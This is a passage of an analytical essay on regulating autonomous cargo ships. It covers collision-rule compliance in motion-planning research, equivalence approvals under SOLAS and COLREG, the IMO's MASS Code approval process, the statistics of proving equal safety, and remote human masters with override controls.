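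The results are good when two vessels meet and both follow the rules. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters without a collision or a breach of the rules. In one crossing, the stand-on vessel had not yet started to move, so the give-way vessel's planned path went straight ahead. Two seconds later, once the stand-on vessel had gathered speed, the give-way vessel turned to starboard to pass behind it.

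In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), simulated ships that all ran the same model never collided, and they reached their destinations about 98% of the time. The container ship's tracks complied with the encoded rules in 95% of cases and the tanker's in 85%, mainly because the tanker did worse at giving way in crossings. When the researchers added 15 seconds to the manoeuvre time, which the regulations don't specify, the tanker's compliance with the crossing rule rose to 98% and its overall compliance to 92%.

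The same researchers ran 2,000 scenarios in which one other vessel did not use their model. Compliance was 96% for the container ship and 92% for the tanker, but there were some collisions, which happened when the other vessel did not react as the rules require. Rule 17 gives the stand-on vessel its choices for this situation, so a vessel can score high on compliance and still fail where judgement matters most. Some tests leave out these choices. For example, *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) checks only the three rules under which the autonomous vessel must give way.

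Encounters between several vessels are the best test of judgement. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) simulated seven encounters of two to four vessels in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*. They ranked avoiding a collision above every other duty, as Rule 2 does, but did not rank the duties to give way and to stand on against each other, because the regulations do not rank them. Each vessel chose a complete path from a fixed set before the encounter began. The program then searched for equilibria, which are combinations of paths in which no vessel could better meet its own priorities by changing only its own path.

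No vessels collided, but several broke rules. The researchers checked whether the vessel could have avoided each breach. They called a breach forced if every path that avoided it made the vessel do worse on some duty of higher or unranked priority, and all 13 breaches met this definition.

| Encounter | Vessels | Stand-on duties broken | Give-way duties broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
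| Crossing, one vessel fishing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Triangle, one vessel fishing | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Vessels of different classes | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| "Gauntlet" | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In the triangle, each vessel had to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. All three turned to starboard, which seems sensible but broke Rule 17. They would score worse for this on a test that only counted breaches.

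"Forced" is a lenient label, however. The two kinds of duty are unranked, so a vessel may break either one if keeping it would mean doing worse on the other. The law also left many outcomes open, since the triangle had 102 equilibria when the vessels considered only legal duties, and 17 when each vessel also preferred a short, quick route. The vessels settled on one by exchanging proposals, which a crewed tanker would not do. This took about 11 messages on average under one method and 159 under another.

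Lercher and colleagues also tested whether they could identify a vessel that ignored the rules and drove straight for its goal at full speed. They identified it in three cases out of four. In the fourth, it was the stand-on vessel in relation to both of the others, so the rules required it to drive straight ahead.

### Encoding the practice

One answer is to write the ordinary practice of seamen into the software, as thresholds and an order of priority. Verma and colleagues have gone furthest with this, drawing on the treaty, handbooks and court decisions. Their program first checks whether danger is imminent, in which case Rule 2(b) allows any proportionate manoeuvre. It then checks the status of each vessel, the visibility, any narrow channel or traffic lane, and the type of encounter, before it resolves conflicts and chooses an action. It logs every rule it applied or overrode, so that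 a court could follow its reasoning. They report that the program reproduced experts' decisions in three worked scenarios, including one with several vessels.

The scheme seems to contain a legal mistake, though. It ranks the duty to follow a traffic lane above the duty of an overtaking vessel to keep clear. But Rule 13, on overtaking, applies "notwithstanding anything contained in" the other steering rules, and Rule 10, on traffic lanes, relieves no vessel of its obligations under any other rule. For their ranking the researchers cite *The Canberra Star* (1962), which, according to the UK Supreme Court in *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)* (2021), concerned a vessel on its final approach to a narrow channel. The mistake is as much a reason to write the priorities down as a reason not to, because anyone can find and correct it in a published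 list, whereas the same mistake in a neural network might go unnoticed until two ships had collided.

The Supreme Court's decision shows how encoded practice can go out of date. It concerned a 2015 collision between the *Ever Smart*, which was leaving the port of Jebel Ali, and the *Alexandra 1*, which was waiting outside for a pilot. The ships had approached each other on a steady bearing for more than 20 minutes. The High Court and the Court of Appeal held that the crossing rules did not apply, partly because the *Alexandra 1* was not on a steady course. Norton Rose Fulbright then asked, reasonably, how many degrees a ship's course could vary before a program should treat it as unsteady. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the rules did not require a steady course, that they did apply, and that the *Alexandra 1* should have kept clear. A program that followed the Court of Appeal's ruling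 would not have applied the crossing rules, so it would have treated neither ship as the give-way vessel.

The decision also supports the case for encoding the rules. The owners of the *Alexandra 1* had argued that ships could rely on good seamanship if the crossing rules did not apply. The UK Supreme Court replied that it is inherently safer for two crossing ships to know which must keep clear than for each to take "seamanlike but otherwise unspecified" action. Rainey and Jacobs (2021) add in their case note, *“EVER SMART” collision with “ALEXANDRA 1”*, that one rule displaces another only as far as is strictly necessary to avoid danger and uncertainty. So seamanship has less room to override the specific rules than some writers on autonomous ships suggest, and a program that applies those rules strictly will often be right.

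The ship's software will still miss cases its developer didn't foresee. Suppose a boat on the cargo ship's port side is hauling nets but shows only the lights of an ordinary power-driven vessel, so that the cargo ship appears to be the stand-on vessel. NOAA's text of Rule 3 defines a fishing vessel by gear that restricts its ability to manoeuvre, whatever lights it shows, and Rule 18 requires power-driven vessels to keep out of its way. An officer who saw a floodlit deck moving at three knots would suspect nets and keep clear. A developer could add a rule about slow boats with floodlit decks, but only after thinking of the case, and there will always be others.

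Developers also choose different numerical thresholds. Lighthouse (2023), a Swedish maritime research centre, notes that the parameters for avoiding close encounters may vary with the algorithm and its settings, so two properly approved ships could start to turn at quite different distances. Fuzzy logic replaces a sharp cut-off with degrees, but someone must still decide how to separate one degree from the next. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a system that recommends "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust" and attaches a level of confidence.

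### Judging by results

If nobody can write the practice down completely, a regulator could judge a ship by whether it arrives without hitting anything, rather than by how it decides. Some developers already train their systems this way. In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a navigation program in simulation by rewarding progress towards the destination and heavily penalising collisions and crossing boundaries. They report that it then successfully navigated a 17-ton vessel in congested waters without further training. They argue that rule-based systems can become indecisive or too cautious when several vessels meet.

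This approach has some basis in the law, since Rule 8 requires a result, passing at a safe distance. It also means a machine does not have to imitate human reasoning. But even a badly run ship may go years without a collision, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety until the fleet is large. A ship may also owe its clean record to other ships. If the cargo ship ignores the bulk carrier and the bulk carrier swerves at the last minute, both arrive safely and the cargo ship's record is still clean. A better measure would be how often other vessels have to take avoiding action that the rules did not require of them. Lercher and colleagues' test for rule-breakers comes closer to this, because it compares what each vessel did with what the rules allowed, given the others' paths.

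### A standard of seamanship for machines

The remaining option is to let a separate standard develop, the ordinary practice of competent machines. This has some merit because the human standard is too lenient for a machine in some ways and too demanding in others. The average good master gets tired and has only one pair of eyes, so a ship with thermal cameras and software that doesn't tire could perform much worse than its equipment allows and still match that master. But a master can also answer the radio and guess from a stranger's voice that something is wrong. According to Marine Link, US courts have consistently held ships liable for collisions when they failed to use sound signals properly or to answer calls, and it is not yet clear whether speech recognition will satisfy those courts.

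But few autonomous ships are in service, so their ordinary practice is whatever a handful of developers have programmed, and a standard based on it would automatically approve those developers' choices. The MASS Code does not solve this problem, because it relies on the existing collision regulations, including the ordinary practice of seamen. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* describes the code as largely goal-based. Norton Rose Fulbright expected the human standard to apply until there was clear guidance to the contrary, and noted that courts already regard over-reliance on technology as poor seamanship.

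The most serious objection comes from the crews of other ships. An officer on a stand-on vessel holds course because give-way vessels usually turn at about the distance where that officer would. Verma and colleagues report that mariners describe good seamanship as cooperative manoeuvring that keeps the whole traffic situation stable, and that they doubt opaque software can do it. A machine that waits until the last safe moment because it can calculate that moment exactly may never hit anything, but it will frighten the officers it meets, and some will turn the wrong way. The UK Supreme Court made a similar point about the rules, which it said must work uniformly for professionals and amateurs, in large and small vessels.

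This objection applies to what other ships can observe: when the ship turns, how far, and whether it signals. It does not apply to how well the ship watches or how quickly it calculates, so courts and regulators could expect a machine to notice and predict better than a person while holding its manoeuvres to the practice seafarers know. If the ship's cameras detected the bulk carrier at eight miles, failing to recognise the danger until two miles would be inexcusable. When the ship gave way, it would still have to make the kind of early, substantial turn that Rule 16 requires and the officer on the other bridge expects.

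## Approval on the ground of equivalent safety

The owner of the cargo ship with the empty bridge will want to know before any collision whether a court would accept cameras as a look-out. Equivalence, which means accepting a substitute shown to be at least as safe, can settle some such questions in advance. It suits machines because it compares performance and does not depend on what "sight" meant in 1972. But the collision regulations give flag States almost no power to use it, and the comparison is much harder to make for a ship's whole watch than for a fire pump.

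### Equivalents under SOLAS

Regulation I/5 of SOLAS gives the flag State a general power to allow a substitute where SOLAS requires a ship to carry a particular "fitting, material, appliance or apparatus", or to make some other particular provision. The flag State must be satisfied, "by trial thereof or otherwise", that the substitute is at least as effective. It must then send the details, with a report on any trials, to the IMO, which circulates them to other governments. Those governments have no vote on the decision.

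Regulation V/3 also allows a flag State to grant an individual ship a partial or conditional exemption or equivalent under chapter V, on safety of navigation, if the voyage makes full application of the chapter "unreasonable or unnecessary". Relevant conditions include the distance from shore, the length and nature of the voyage, and the absence of general navigational hazards. The flag State must also consider the effect on the safety of all other ships, and report its decisions and reasons to the IMO every year. For example, regulation V/24 requires that it be possible to take manual control of the steering immediately in heavy traffic or poor visibility. A flag State might relax this for a small ship that shuttles along a sheltered coast, but it could hardly do so for one that crosses a busy strait at night.

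The IMO's guidelines on alternatives and equivalents, MSC.1/Circ.1455, set out a procedure for using such powers. The submitter, usually an owner, builder or designer, analyses the risks of the new design and compares them with those of a conventional design that follows the rules, or with limits agreed beforehand. The flag State's administration decides whether to approve the design, often with technical help from a classification society.

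Governments wrote these powers mainly with equipment in mind. An engineer can expose two fire detectors to the same smoke and compare their response times, but there is no performance specification for a watchkeeping officer. In SOLAS regulation I/5, only the word "provision" could cover a person's work. SOLAS gives the flag State more freedom over crew size, because its rule on manning sets no number. STCW regulation I/13 allows a flag State to authorise trials of automated systems for a limited period, as another way of performing duties under the convention, if they provide at least the same degree of safety.

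### The narrow exception in COLREG

COLREG has no general power of this kind. Under Rule 1(e), a vessel's government determines the "closest possible compliance" when the vessel's special construction or purpose prevents it from fully complying with the rules on the number, position, range or arc of visibility of lights and shapes, or on the placing and characteristics of sound-signalling equipment. An aircraft carrier, for instance, may be unable to carry its masthead lights where the rules require them. Rule 1(e) does not mention the look-out, safe speed or the duty to give way.

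One could therefore argue that no flag State can approve an equivalent look-out. The drafters listed the departures that a government may authorise, and they would probably not have specified details as small as the position of a lamp if governments were already free to replace the watch. This argument is convincing but incomplete. Rule 5 also protects the people on the ferry that the cargo ship meets, and the cargo ship's flag State cannot give up that protection on their behalf.

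But the argument proves only that a flag State cannot excuse a ship from Rule 5. If a camera counts as sight and the software makes a full appraisal, the ship complies and needs no excuse. The flag State's approval would then be evidence that a competent authority had examined the system and considered it adequate, which a foreign court could give weight to or reject. On the literal reading, even extensive test results would not help, because a camera does not count as sight.

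Even on the functional reading, a certificate could not establish that a ship complies with Rule 5, because it covers what a system can do and the rule requires the ship to actually keep a look-out at all times. A ship with an approved radar still breaks the rule if nobody uses the radar properly, and a ship with approved cameras could break it when salt covers the lenses.

Local law leaves some room for experiment. Rule 1(b) preserves special rules that authorities make for harbours, rivers and other inland waters connected with the high seas, though these must conform as closely as possible to COLREG. A port could therefore specify an electronic look-out for ferries that never leave its harbour, but its rules would not apply to the cargo ship once it was out in the strait.

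The MASS Code preserves the difference between the two treaties. Under the Code, a flag State that accepts compliance with it in place of a SOLAS requirement should record the exemption or equivalent on the ship's SOLAS certificates. The Code has no similar provision for COLREG. The ship's official record has a section for authorised deviations from "applicable rules and regulations". An official could write "Rule 5" there, but the form creates no power to authorise the deviation. The Code also states that an autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ships.

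### From separate equivalents to a single code

The scoping exercise that ended in 2021 considered four options for each treaty: governments could use its existing provisions on equivalents or agree on interpretations; amend the treaty; write a new instrument; or do none of these. For some instruments, interpretation alone risked "confusion and contradiction", according to the exercise. For example, if one treaty allows a master to work ashore but another requires the master to be aboard, an owner who keeps the master ashore complies with the first and breaches the second.

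The Maritime Safety Committee preferred a new goal-based instrument, which would set objectives and leave the means largely open. IMO reported at the time that the instrument was to suit all four degrees of autonomy and address the gaps in existing treaties together. The law firm Haynes Boone reads this as a choice against relying on equivalents, interpretations or amendments to the existing instruments. Many of the gaps the firm lists concern tasks people do on board, such as firefighting and watchkeeping. Separate equivalents would have had to address each of these gaps ship by ship.

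However, the Code's approval process reintroduced equivalence by following the main principles of MSC.1/Circ.1455. A flag State therefore now makes much the same comparison for an entire autonomous ship as it used to make for a piece of equipment.

The committee adopted the Code at its 111th session, held on 13–22 May 2026 according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111*. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, though the resolution invites governments to apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable. The Code excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. It applies only where the flag State considers compliance with other instruments "impracticable or insufficient", so a better autopilot alone does not bring a ship under it.

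The Code is non-mandatory, so its provisions use "should" where a treaty would use "shall". The resolution urges governments to facilitate the operation of ships that comply, but it allows additional safety measures within each government's own jurisdiction. A coastal State could therefore require more of the cargo ship than the ship's flag State did. Before the Code, the industry relied on experimental approvals and arrangements with individual flag States, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. The Code gives flag States a common procedure but does not oblige them to accept each other's results.

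| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Adoption of the non-mandatory Code |
| 1 July 2026 | The Code takes effect |
| December 2026 | Committee session on the experience-building phase |
| 2028 | Work begins on a mandatory Code |
| 1 July 2030 | Target for adopting the mandatory Code |
| 1 January 2032 | Planned entry into force through a new SOLAS chapter |

The dates for the mandatory Code are targets. Lloyd's Register, a classification society, also expects it to be in force on 1 January 2032, but the IMO's road map includes assessing whether the Code is mature enough and possibly changing that date.

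Until then, governments are supposed to learn from ships in service during what the IMO calls an experience-building phase. The May session produced a draft framework for this phase, according to the trade site Infomarine, and left the rest to the committee's next session. That session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)*, 2026), so in early December governments have still not decided what data to collect. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the session is due to re-establish a working group on the framework, and the Coast Guard expects it to finish the framework. Shipping Australia, an industry body, wants the phase to be a "stress test" of the Code and not a passive reporting exercise. The outcome matters because the case for equal safety will depend on how many hours of comparable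 operation governments can put together.

### How a flag State approves an autonomous ship

Approval under the Code has five steps, some of which can run at the same time:

1. In preliminary design, the submitter describes the ship and its intended operation, makes a first risk assessment, and drafts the approval basis, which contains the requirements the ship will have to meet.
2. For approval of the preliminary design, the submitter adds a fuller risk assessment, a division of tasks between people and machines, a list of deviations from existing rules, and a plan for testing.
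3. The submitter then tests the systems and the ship according to that plan, with simulation where it helps.
4. For final approval, the submitter summarises why the ship is equivalent and declares that it meets the approval basis.
5. In operation, the ship must keep to the conditions of its approval, and a change in the assumptions behind them reopens the relevant part of the risk assessment.

The main document throughout the approval process is the concept of operations. For the cargo ship, it would describe which functions the software performs on each part of the voyage, who supervises them and from where, and what happens if the link to shore fails. The owner could not propose operating the ship without human supervision, because the Code requires a human master with the means to intervene in every mode of operation.

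The risk assessment starts by identifying what could go wrong. Designers should eliminate hazards where they can and add independent safeguards against the rest, with more safeguards for greater risks. They must consider both single failures and events that could affect several systems at once. IMO lists several suitable methods, including STPA, which looks for accidents that happen even though every part works as designed. Running over the nets of the fishing boat that showed the wrong lights would be such an accident.

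The test plan should cover high-risk functions, incorrect and unexpected inputs, the system's reactions to faults, and its fail-safe modes. The Code recommends simulations or model tests before full-scale tests, but simulation should not replace full-scale tests. The flag State may issue a provisional certificate after the submitter has tested the individual systems and the flag State has accepted any simulation results. This certificate allows the ship to start operating for a set period in a set area while full-scale tests continue. Extra safeguards should be in place during this time, and the ship may run in a different mode from the one intended for later. For example, a crew could stay on the bridge.

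A ship that passes receives a MASS Safety Certificate from the flag State or an organisation it recognises. Any remote operations centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates. Surveyors return for annual, intermediate and renewal surveys, and after major modifications. If the ship changes flag, the certificate lapses, and the new flag State should issue another only when it is "fully satisfied" that the ship complies, so it doesn't have to rely on the previous flag State's judgement.

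### Operational envelopes and fallback states

The approval applies only within an operational envelope, because no flag State could sensibly approve software for every sea and every kind of weather. The Code's framework for the concept of operations suggests limits on wind, waves, visibility, water depth, communications coverage and traffic, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. Each system on the ship has its own narrower set of conditions, called an operational design domain.

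Suppose the cargo ship's envelope allows it to sail in visibility of two miles or more, with no more than eight other ships within six miles (these figures are invented). If one of its three thermal cameras fails, that camera has left its design domain. The ship is then in a degraded state, but it may carry on if the other two cameras are enough to keep it within the envelope. If visibility drops to one mile, the ship itself has left the envelope and must enter a fallback state, which its designers have defined and tested in advance. It might slow down and hold its position, or steer for a safe anchorage. If the fallback does not contain the problem, a contingency plan takes over.

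Choosing a fallback state is difficult at sea because a ship can't pull over and stopping is not always safe. The Code therefore allows for several fallback states. More than one may have to be available at any time, depending on the risk assessment, and none should involve an intolerable risk.

Under COLREG, other ships must keep out of the way of a vessel that is "not under command", meaning one that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of "some exceptional circumstance". An engine failure may qualify, but holding position in fog because the ship's program prescribes it probably does not if the ship can still manoeuvre. Such a ship would still have to obey the steering rules in its fallback state, when its sensors may be least able to help it do so.

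The arrangement depends on each autonomous system being able to detect whether it is operating within its design domain, which the Code requires. This is fairly easy for wind speed, which an instrument measures, but much harder for traffic, because a system that detects eight vessels and misses three unlit fishing boats will register that it is still within its domain. An approval should therefore base limits on conditions the ship can measure reliably, and leave a generous margin around those it can't.

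### What people expect of a conventional ship

The Code's standard for all this is a level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The phrase appears in the preamble, the objectives, the criteria for approval and the chapter on risk assessment, but the Code does not define it. The chapter on security has stricter wording, "not less than that of a conventional ship". The drafters may not have meant anything by the difference, but what people expect of ships can differ greatly from how ships perform.

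People expect a conventional ship to have an alert officer on the bridge and a second person on look-out after dark, but on some ships a tired officer keeps watch alone. Regulators could therefore compare the software with a ship that follows the rules or with the average ship. The first benchmark requires the software to match a good watch, but nobody has a collision rate for ships that always keep one. A rate may be available for the average ship, but it includes collisions caused by bad watchkeeping. The first benchmark fits the word "expected" better. Regulators could apply it to individual functions and treat the actual accident rate as an upper limit for the ship as a whole. British law on automated vehicles similarly compares them with a "careful and competent" human driver.

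It also matters whose safety is counted. A ship with nobody aboard could collide more often than a conventional ship and still cause fewer deaths overall, because it has no crew aboard to be killed. A flag State that compared only total deaths might approve it, even though people on fishing boats and ferries would be at greater risk. Regulation V/3 of SOLAS guards against this by requiring flag States to consider the safety of all other ships. The Code also aims to let all ships coexist "without impeding or negatively impacting each other". The ship should therefore pose no higher risk to others than a conventional ship does, however much it reduces the risk to crew.

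### How long a clean record must be

The obvious way to prove equal safety is to run the ship and count its collisions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that conventional ships have one serious collision per 100,000 hours under way. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of having none in *T* hours is

$$P(\text{no collisions}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the autonomous ship's rate is no higher than the conventional rate, λ₀, *T* must be long enough that a ship with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. So

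$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda_0} \approx \frac{3}{0.00001} = 300{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

This is about 34 years for one ship that never stops. Any collision makes the requirement longer:

| Collisions during the test | Hours needed | Ship-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 54 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 72 |

A ship that is safe enough can also easily fail the test. The test is designed so that a ship exactly as safe as a conventional one has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 hours without a collision. A ship twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. In practice, a submitter who wants to prove equivalent safety this way needs a ship that is much safer than a conventional one.

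A short trial can fail to reveal that a ship is dangerous. A ship ten times as dangerous as a conventional one has a 42% chance of completing a full year at sea without a collision, and a provisional certificate may cover less than a year.

The operational envelope makes the comparison harder still. If the cargo ship sails only in clear weather, it should be compared with conventional ships in clear weather, which presumably collide less often. If they collide once per 300,000 hours in those conditions, the test would need about 900,000 hours, or 103 ship-years. A month in mid-ocean may also involve fewer close encounters than a night in the Singapore Strait, so it would be better to count encounters than hours, and to report them by type.

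If a crew stays aboard during the trial, a clean record is partly due to the crew. An officer who takes over whenever the software is slow to act may prevent the collisions that the trial was supposed to reveal. The submitter should log each intervention and work out what the ship would have done without it. This is possible because the Code requires records detailed enough to restore the ship's operations and automated decisions, though the minimum storage period is only 30 days.

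Near misses provide evidence sooner. If they happen 100 times as often as collisions, about 3,000 hours without one would support the same kind of claim about the near-miss rate, and a ship can sail that long in about four months. But the ratio of near misses to collisions may differ for software. A ship that calculates its passing distance precisely might often pass close to others without much danger, and one that fails to detect a small boat might hit it without any earlier near miss.

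### Simulation, updates and rare events

Simulation seems to solve the problem of time. A program that runs 1,000 times faster than real life can simulate 300,000 hours in less than two weeks. Testers can also concentrate on difficult encounters. If a ship has one close encounter every ten hours, the illustrative collision rate equals one collision per 10,000 encounters, so about 30,000 simulated encounters without a collision would be enough to support the claim.

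However, the claim would apply only to the simulated sea. Someone had to decide how often other ships break the rules, what fog does to a thermal camera and how a frightened officer reacts, and an error in any of these affects the result. More runs reduce the statistical uncertainty, but they don't correct such errors or include events that nobody thought of. Simulation is better at showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe, because a single convincing failure is enough. It is reasonable for the Code to use simulation before full-scale tests but not in place of them.

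Software updates reduce the value of past experience. Suppose ten identical ships sail continuously and receive new navigation software every three months. Each version then accumulates about 21,900 hours, roughly 7% of the 300,000. Starting from zero after every update would be excessive, since a corrected chart symbol hardly affects how the ship avoids collisions. But a retrained vision system might recognise tankers better and kayaks worse. The Code calls for an additional survey after major modifications, which may include updates that affect a software system's compatibility, security or stability. It also calls for a review of the concept of operations whenever the software changes. It doesn't specify how much of the old evidence still counts. The submitter should have to justify relying on that evidence by showing which functions the update could affect and repeating the earlier tests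 on them.

The formula also assumes that collisions are independent, which is doubtful for a fleet that runs the same program. One officer's misjudgment of a crossing does not lead officers on other ships to make the same mistake, but a fault in how a program handles false satellite positions may affect every ship using it in the area at once. Such a fault could stay hidden through 34 ship-years of good results and then cause several collisions in an afternoon. The Code's risk assessment covers events that disable several systems on one ship, and flag States would do well to also assess faults that could affect several ships running the same program.

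Pooling data could still help a great deal. If ten ships sailed continuously from January 2027 until the target date for the mandatory Code in July 2030, they would accumulate about 35 ship-years, just over the illustrative requirement. But they would all need comparable software and a clean record, and real ships spend part of their time in port. Data from competing developers can't simply be added together, because one company's good record is not evidence that another company's cameras work well. Flag States will therefore have to approve the first ships mainly on engineering analysis and tests, before there is enough accident data to check their judgement.

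## Remote operation and the human master

A flag State with little accident data may be more willing to approve a ship that still has a person in charge. Remote operation allows this without a crew on board. Keeping watch remains a human duty, but the watchkeeper works in a remote operations centre on land, where screens show the ship's camera pictures, radar and alarms. The owner then has to show that the law allows a master and watchkeepers to work ashore and that a person there can take charge in time, but does not have to show that software can appraise a situation or practise seamanship.

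### A master ashore under UNCLOS

Article 94 of UNCLOS requires every ship to be in the charge of a master, but neither it nor STCW's definition of a master specifies where the master must be. A master who spends an evening ashore in port is still the master. Someone in an office who can make the ship turn, slow down or anchor has charge of it in the ordinary sense of the words.

The article also requires a crew whose qualifications and numbers suit the ship. Carey (2017), in *All Hands off Deck?*, points out that UNCLOS, like SOLAS, does not specify a crew size, so flag States have some discretion. In the UK, an owner proposes a safe manning level for the type of ship and voyage, and could propose zero. Singapore's regulations specified a minimum crew for each type of vessel.

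Carey finds further support in English commercial law, under which a ship must be properly manned to be seaworthy. An owner who sends out an unseaworthy ship may lose defences against cargo claims, and sometimes insurance. In *Hong Kong Fir Shipping v Kawasaki* (1962), a judge said that a ship with too few crew might still have been seaworthy if they had been efficient and competent. Carey infers that, with competent operators ashore, the safe number on board could in theory be zero. This inference goes well beyond the case, which concerned a ship with a crew, and even the best operators ashore can't make physical repairs on board.

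Ntovas (2022), in *Functionalism and maritime autonomous surface ships*, proposes reading the UNCLOS manning requirement functionally. On such a reading, a ship is manned if enough qualified people perform the functions that need them, wherever those people are. Ntovas links the proposal to a test for reviewing how a flag State has used its discretion. Without such a test, a flag State could declare any number of people sufficient, and other States would have no standard for disputing it.

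Other parts of UNCLOS are harder to apply to a master ashore. Article 98 obliges States to require masters to help people in danger at sea, as far as they can without serious danger to "the ship, the crew or the passengers". The drafters clearly imagined a master who could order the crew to lower a boat. The MASS Code keeps this duty and includes provisions meant to give the master other ways to perform it. Under the text IMO adopted, the ship should have its own rescue plan, rescue equipment that people can use safely with no crew present, and somewhere safe for them to stay until they reach land. This is better than offering no help, but a person who has been in cold water for an hour may be unable to climb a ladder unaided.

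Remote operation can also make it harder for the flag State to exercise its jurisdiction effectively, as Article 94 requires. A master on board is on a ship that flies the State's flag, but a remote operations centre could be in a third country, where the flag State's inspectors have no right of entry. The flag State can partly solve this problem by refusing to certify a centre that its surveyors cannot visit. According to IMO's report of the session, one State insisted during the debate on the Code that the work be consistent with UNCLOS on the responsibilities of flag States and masters, and reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

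UNCLOS probably allows a ship's master to work from shore, as long as that person really commands the ship. It is much harder to read UNCLOS as allowing a ship with no master.

### Watchkeepers who are not "serving on board"

STCW covers seafarers serving on board, so at first sight, as Carey notes, it does not apply to a ship with nobody aboard. Such a ship would then be exempt from the rule that the officer of the watch must be physically present on the bridge. An owner might welcome this, but the convention's standards for training and rest would not apply either. UNCLOS would still require qualified officers, but it does not specify what they must know about operating a ship remotely.

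A ship with a small crew is in a worse position because the rule about the bridge applies to officers serving on board. If an operator ashore takes over the watch while they sleep, the bridge is empty.

The Code addresses both cases by allowing a flag State to consider a remote operations centre "a directly associated location to the navigational bridge", or part of the machinery space, so that STCW's provisions on watchkeeping may also apply to remote operators. The phrase echoes STCW's exception for places such as the chartroom. If an office in another city counts as such a place, an operator there meets the rule's requirement of physical presence.

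This is a very broad reading of the words. A chartroom is a few steps from the bridge, and an officer who hears something odd can go and look. But a chartroom may have no view of the sea and no controls, while a remote operations centre should have both, so in some ways the centre is more like a bridge than a chartroom is. The provision also brings remote operators under watchkeeping standards that might not otherwise apply to them.

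One delegation told the IMO committee that there was too little experience of remote operation centres to decide the question, and that the provision should not change mandatory requirements such as those on bridge watchkeeping. The committee's working group reaffirmed the text anyway. The delegation was right about the law. A non-mandatory code cannot amend the STCW Convention, so an inspector in a foreign port could still conclude that the bridge had no watchkeeper. IMO plans to develop guidance on training, certification and watchkeeping during the experience-building phase and to write mandatory standards later.

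Until then, under the Code, remote operators should be qualified to at least the level STCW requires and have additional training in remote operations. Carey warned in 2017 that if shore operators must be experienced master mariners, the supply of them will shrink as ships become automated and fewer people go to sea. The Code helps a little by letting a flag State count remote experience as sea service when an operator renews a certificate. This does not apply to a first certificate, so new operators will still need time on crewed ships.

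### Command under the MASS Code

The Code's central rule is that a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene when necessary. Further provisions govern how this works:

- The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre.
- If there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be physically on board too.
- Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time.
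- A master who takes over should first have enough time and information to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre.

An advantage of commanding ships from shore is that masters can work in shifts. On a conventional ship, one master is in command day and night, and an officer must wake the master if something goes wrong. A remote operations centre could bring a rested master on duty every eight hours, though the outgoing master might forget to mention something at each change of command.

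Under the rule about people on board, if two technicians ride along to repair a generator, the master should be aboard with them. Read literally, the rule also applies when a harbour pilot boards, or when a ship without a crew rescues a fisherman in mid-ocean, where no master could join it. The drafters can't have meant to include the rescue, since the chapter on rescue provides for rescued people to communicate with the remote operations centre. The rule makes better sense if it covers only people whose presence the owner has planned. Even so, an owner who moves everyone ashore except one engineer must keep a master on the ship.

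Before the voyage, the software may draw up a voyage plan but should not use it until the master has checked and approved it. During the voyage, the software should alert the master if conditions make a departure from the plan necessary. The master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times.

Under the Code, any crew and remote operators responsible for managing the ship's operations should not only be reachable but always be "able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome of the task. They should be able to interpret what the systems report, check the systems' decisions where appropriate, and override them, with ample time and sufficient information to do so.

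These provisions create a duty to be ready, which is different from a duty to watch. An operator who will get a clear warning 20 minutes before being needed could perhaps read a newspaper until it comes. But the warning will usually come from the same software that needs help, and that software can raise alerts only for problems it detects. If it misjudges the fishing boat with the wrong lights, for example, it detects no problem and raises no alert, so the operator will catch the mistake only by watching the screen. The Code seems to allow for this, since it also calls for an effective watch, with duties designed to maintain attentiveness.

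### Software as an "agent"

The Code defines an agent as "a human or software" responsible for performing or supervising control actions. A control action can be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying one out. So software can be an agent under the Code when it notices another ship, judges the risk of collision or turns to avoid it. These tasks match three of the four jobs of attention.

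The definition covers supervising functions as well as performing them. For each mode of operation, the ship's documents should identify which functions are autonomous, which agents perform them, which supervise them, and where those agents are. A designer could therefore assign one program to steer and another to check the steering. The Code suggests something similar for stability, where an independent supervising function or a human operator should be able to detect failures in the stability monitoring system.

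"Responsible" in this definition means only that somebody has assigned the task to the agent. It does not make software liable or give it legal personality. People still do the fourth job, answering for the result, because the master must be human and, under the Code, software should be traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. This division is more permissive than "human oversight" suggests, because software may do the noticing, judging, acting and much of the checking, as long as a human master is responsible and can step in.

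### Override and lost links

To step in, an operator needs a working override. The Code calls for one at every location from which someone can control the navigation. It should be simple, immediate, and independent of the system it overrides. Independence matters because an operator usually needs the override when the navigation system has gone wrong, and a stop button that works through the same faulty program may do nothing.

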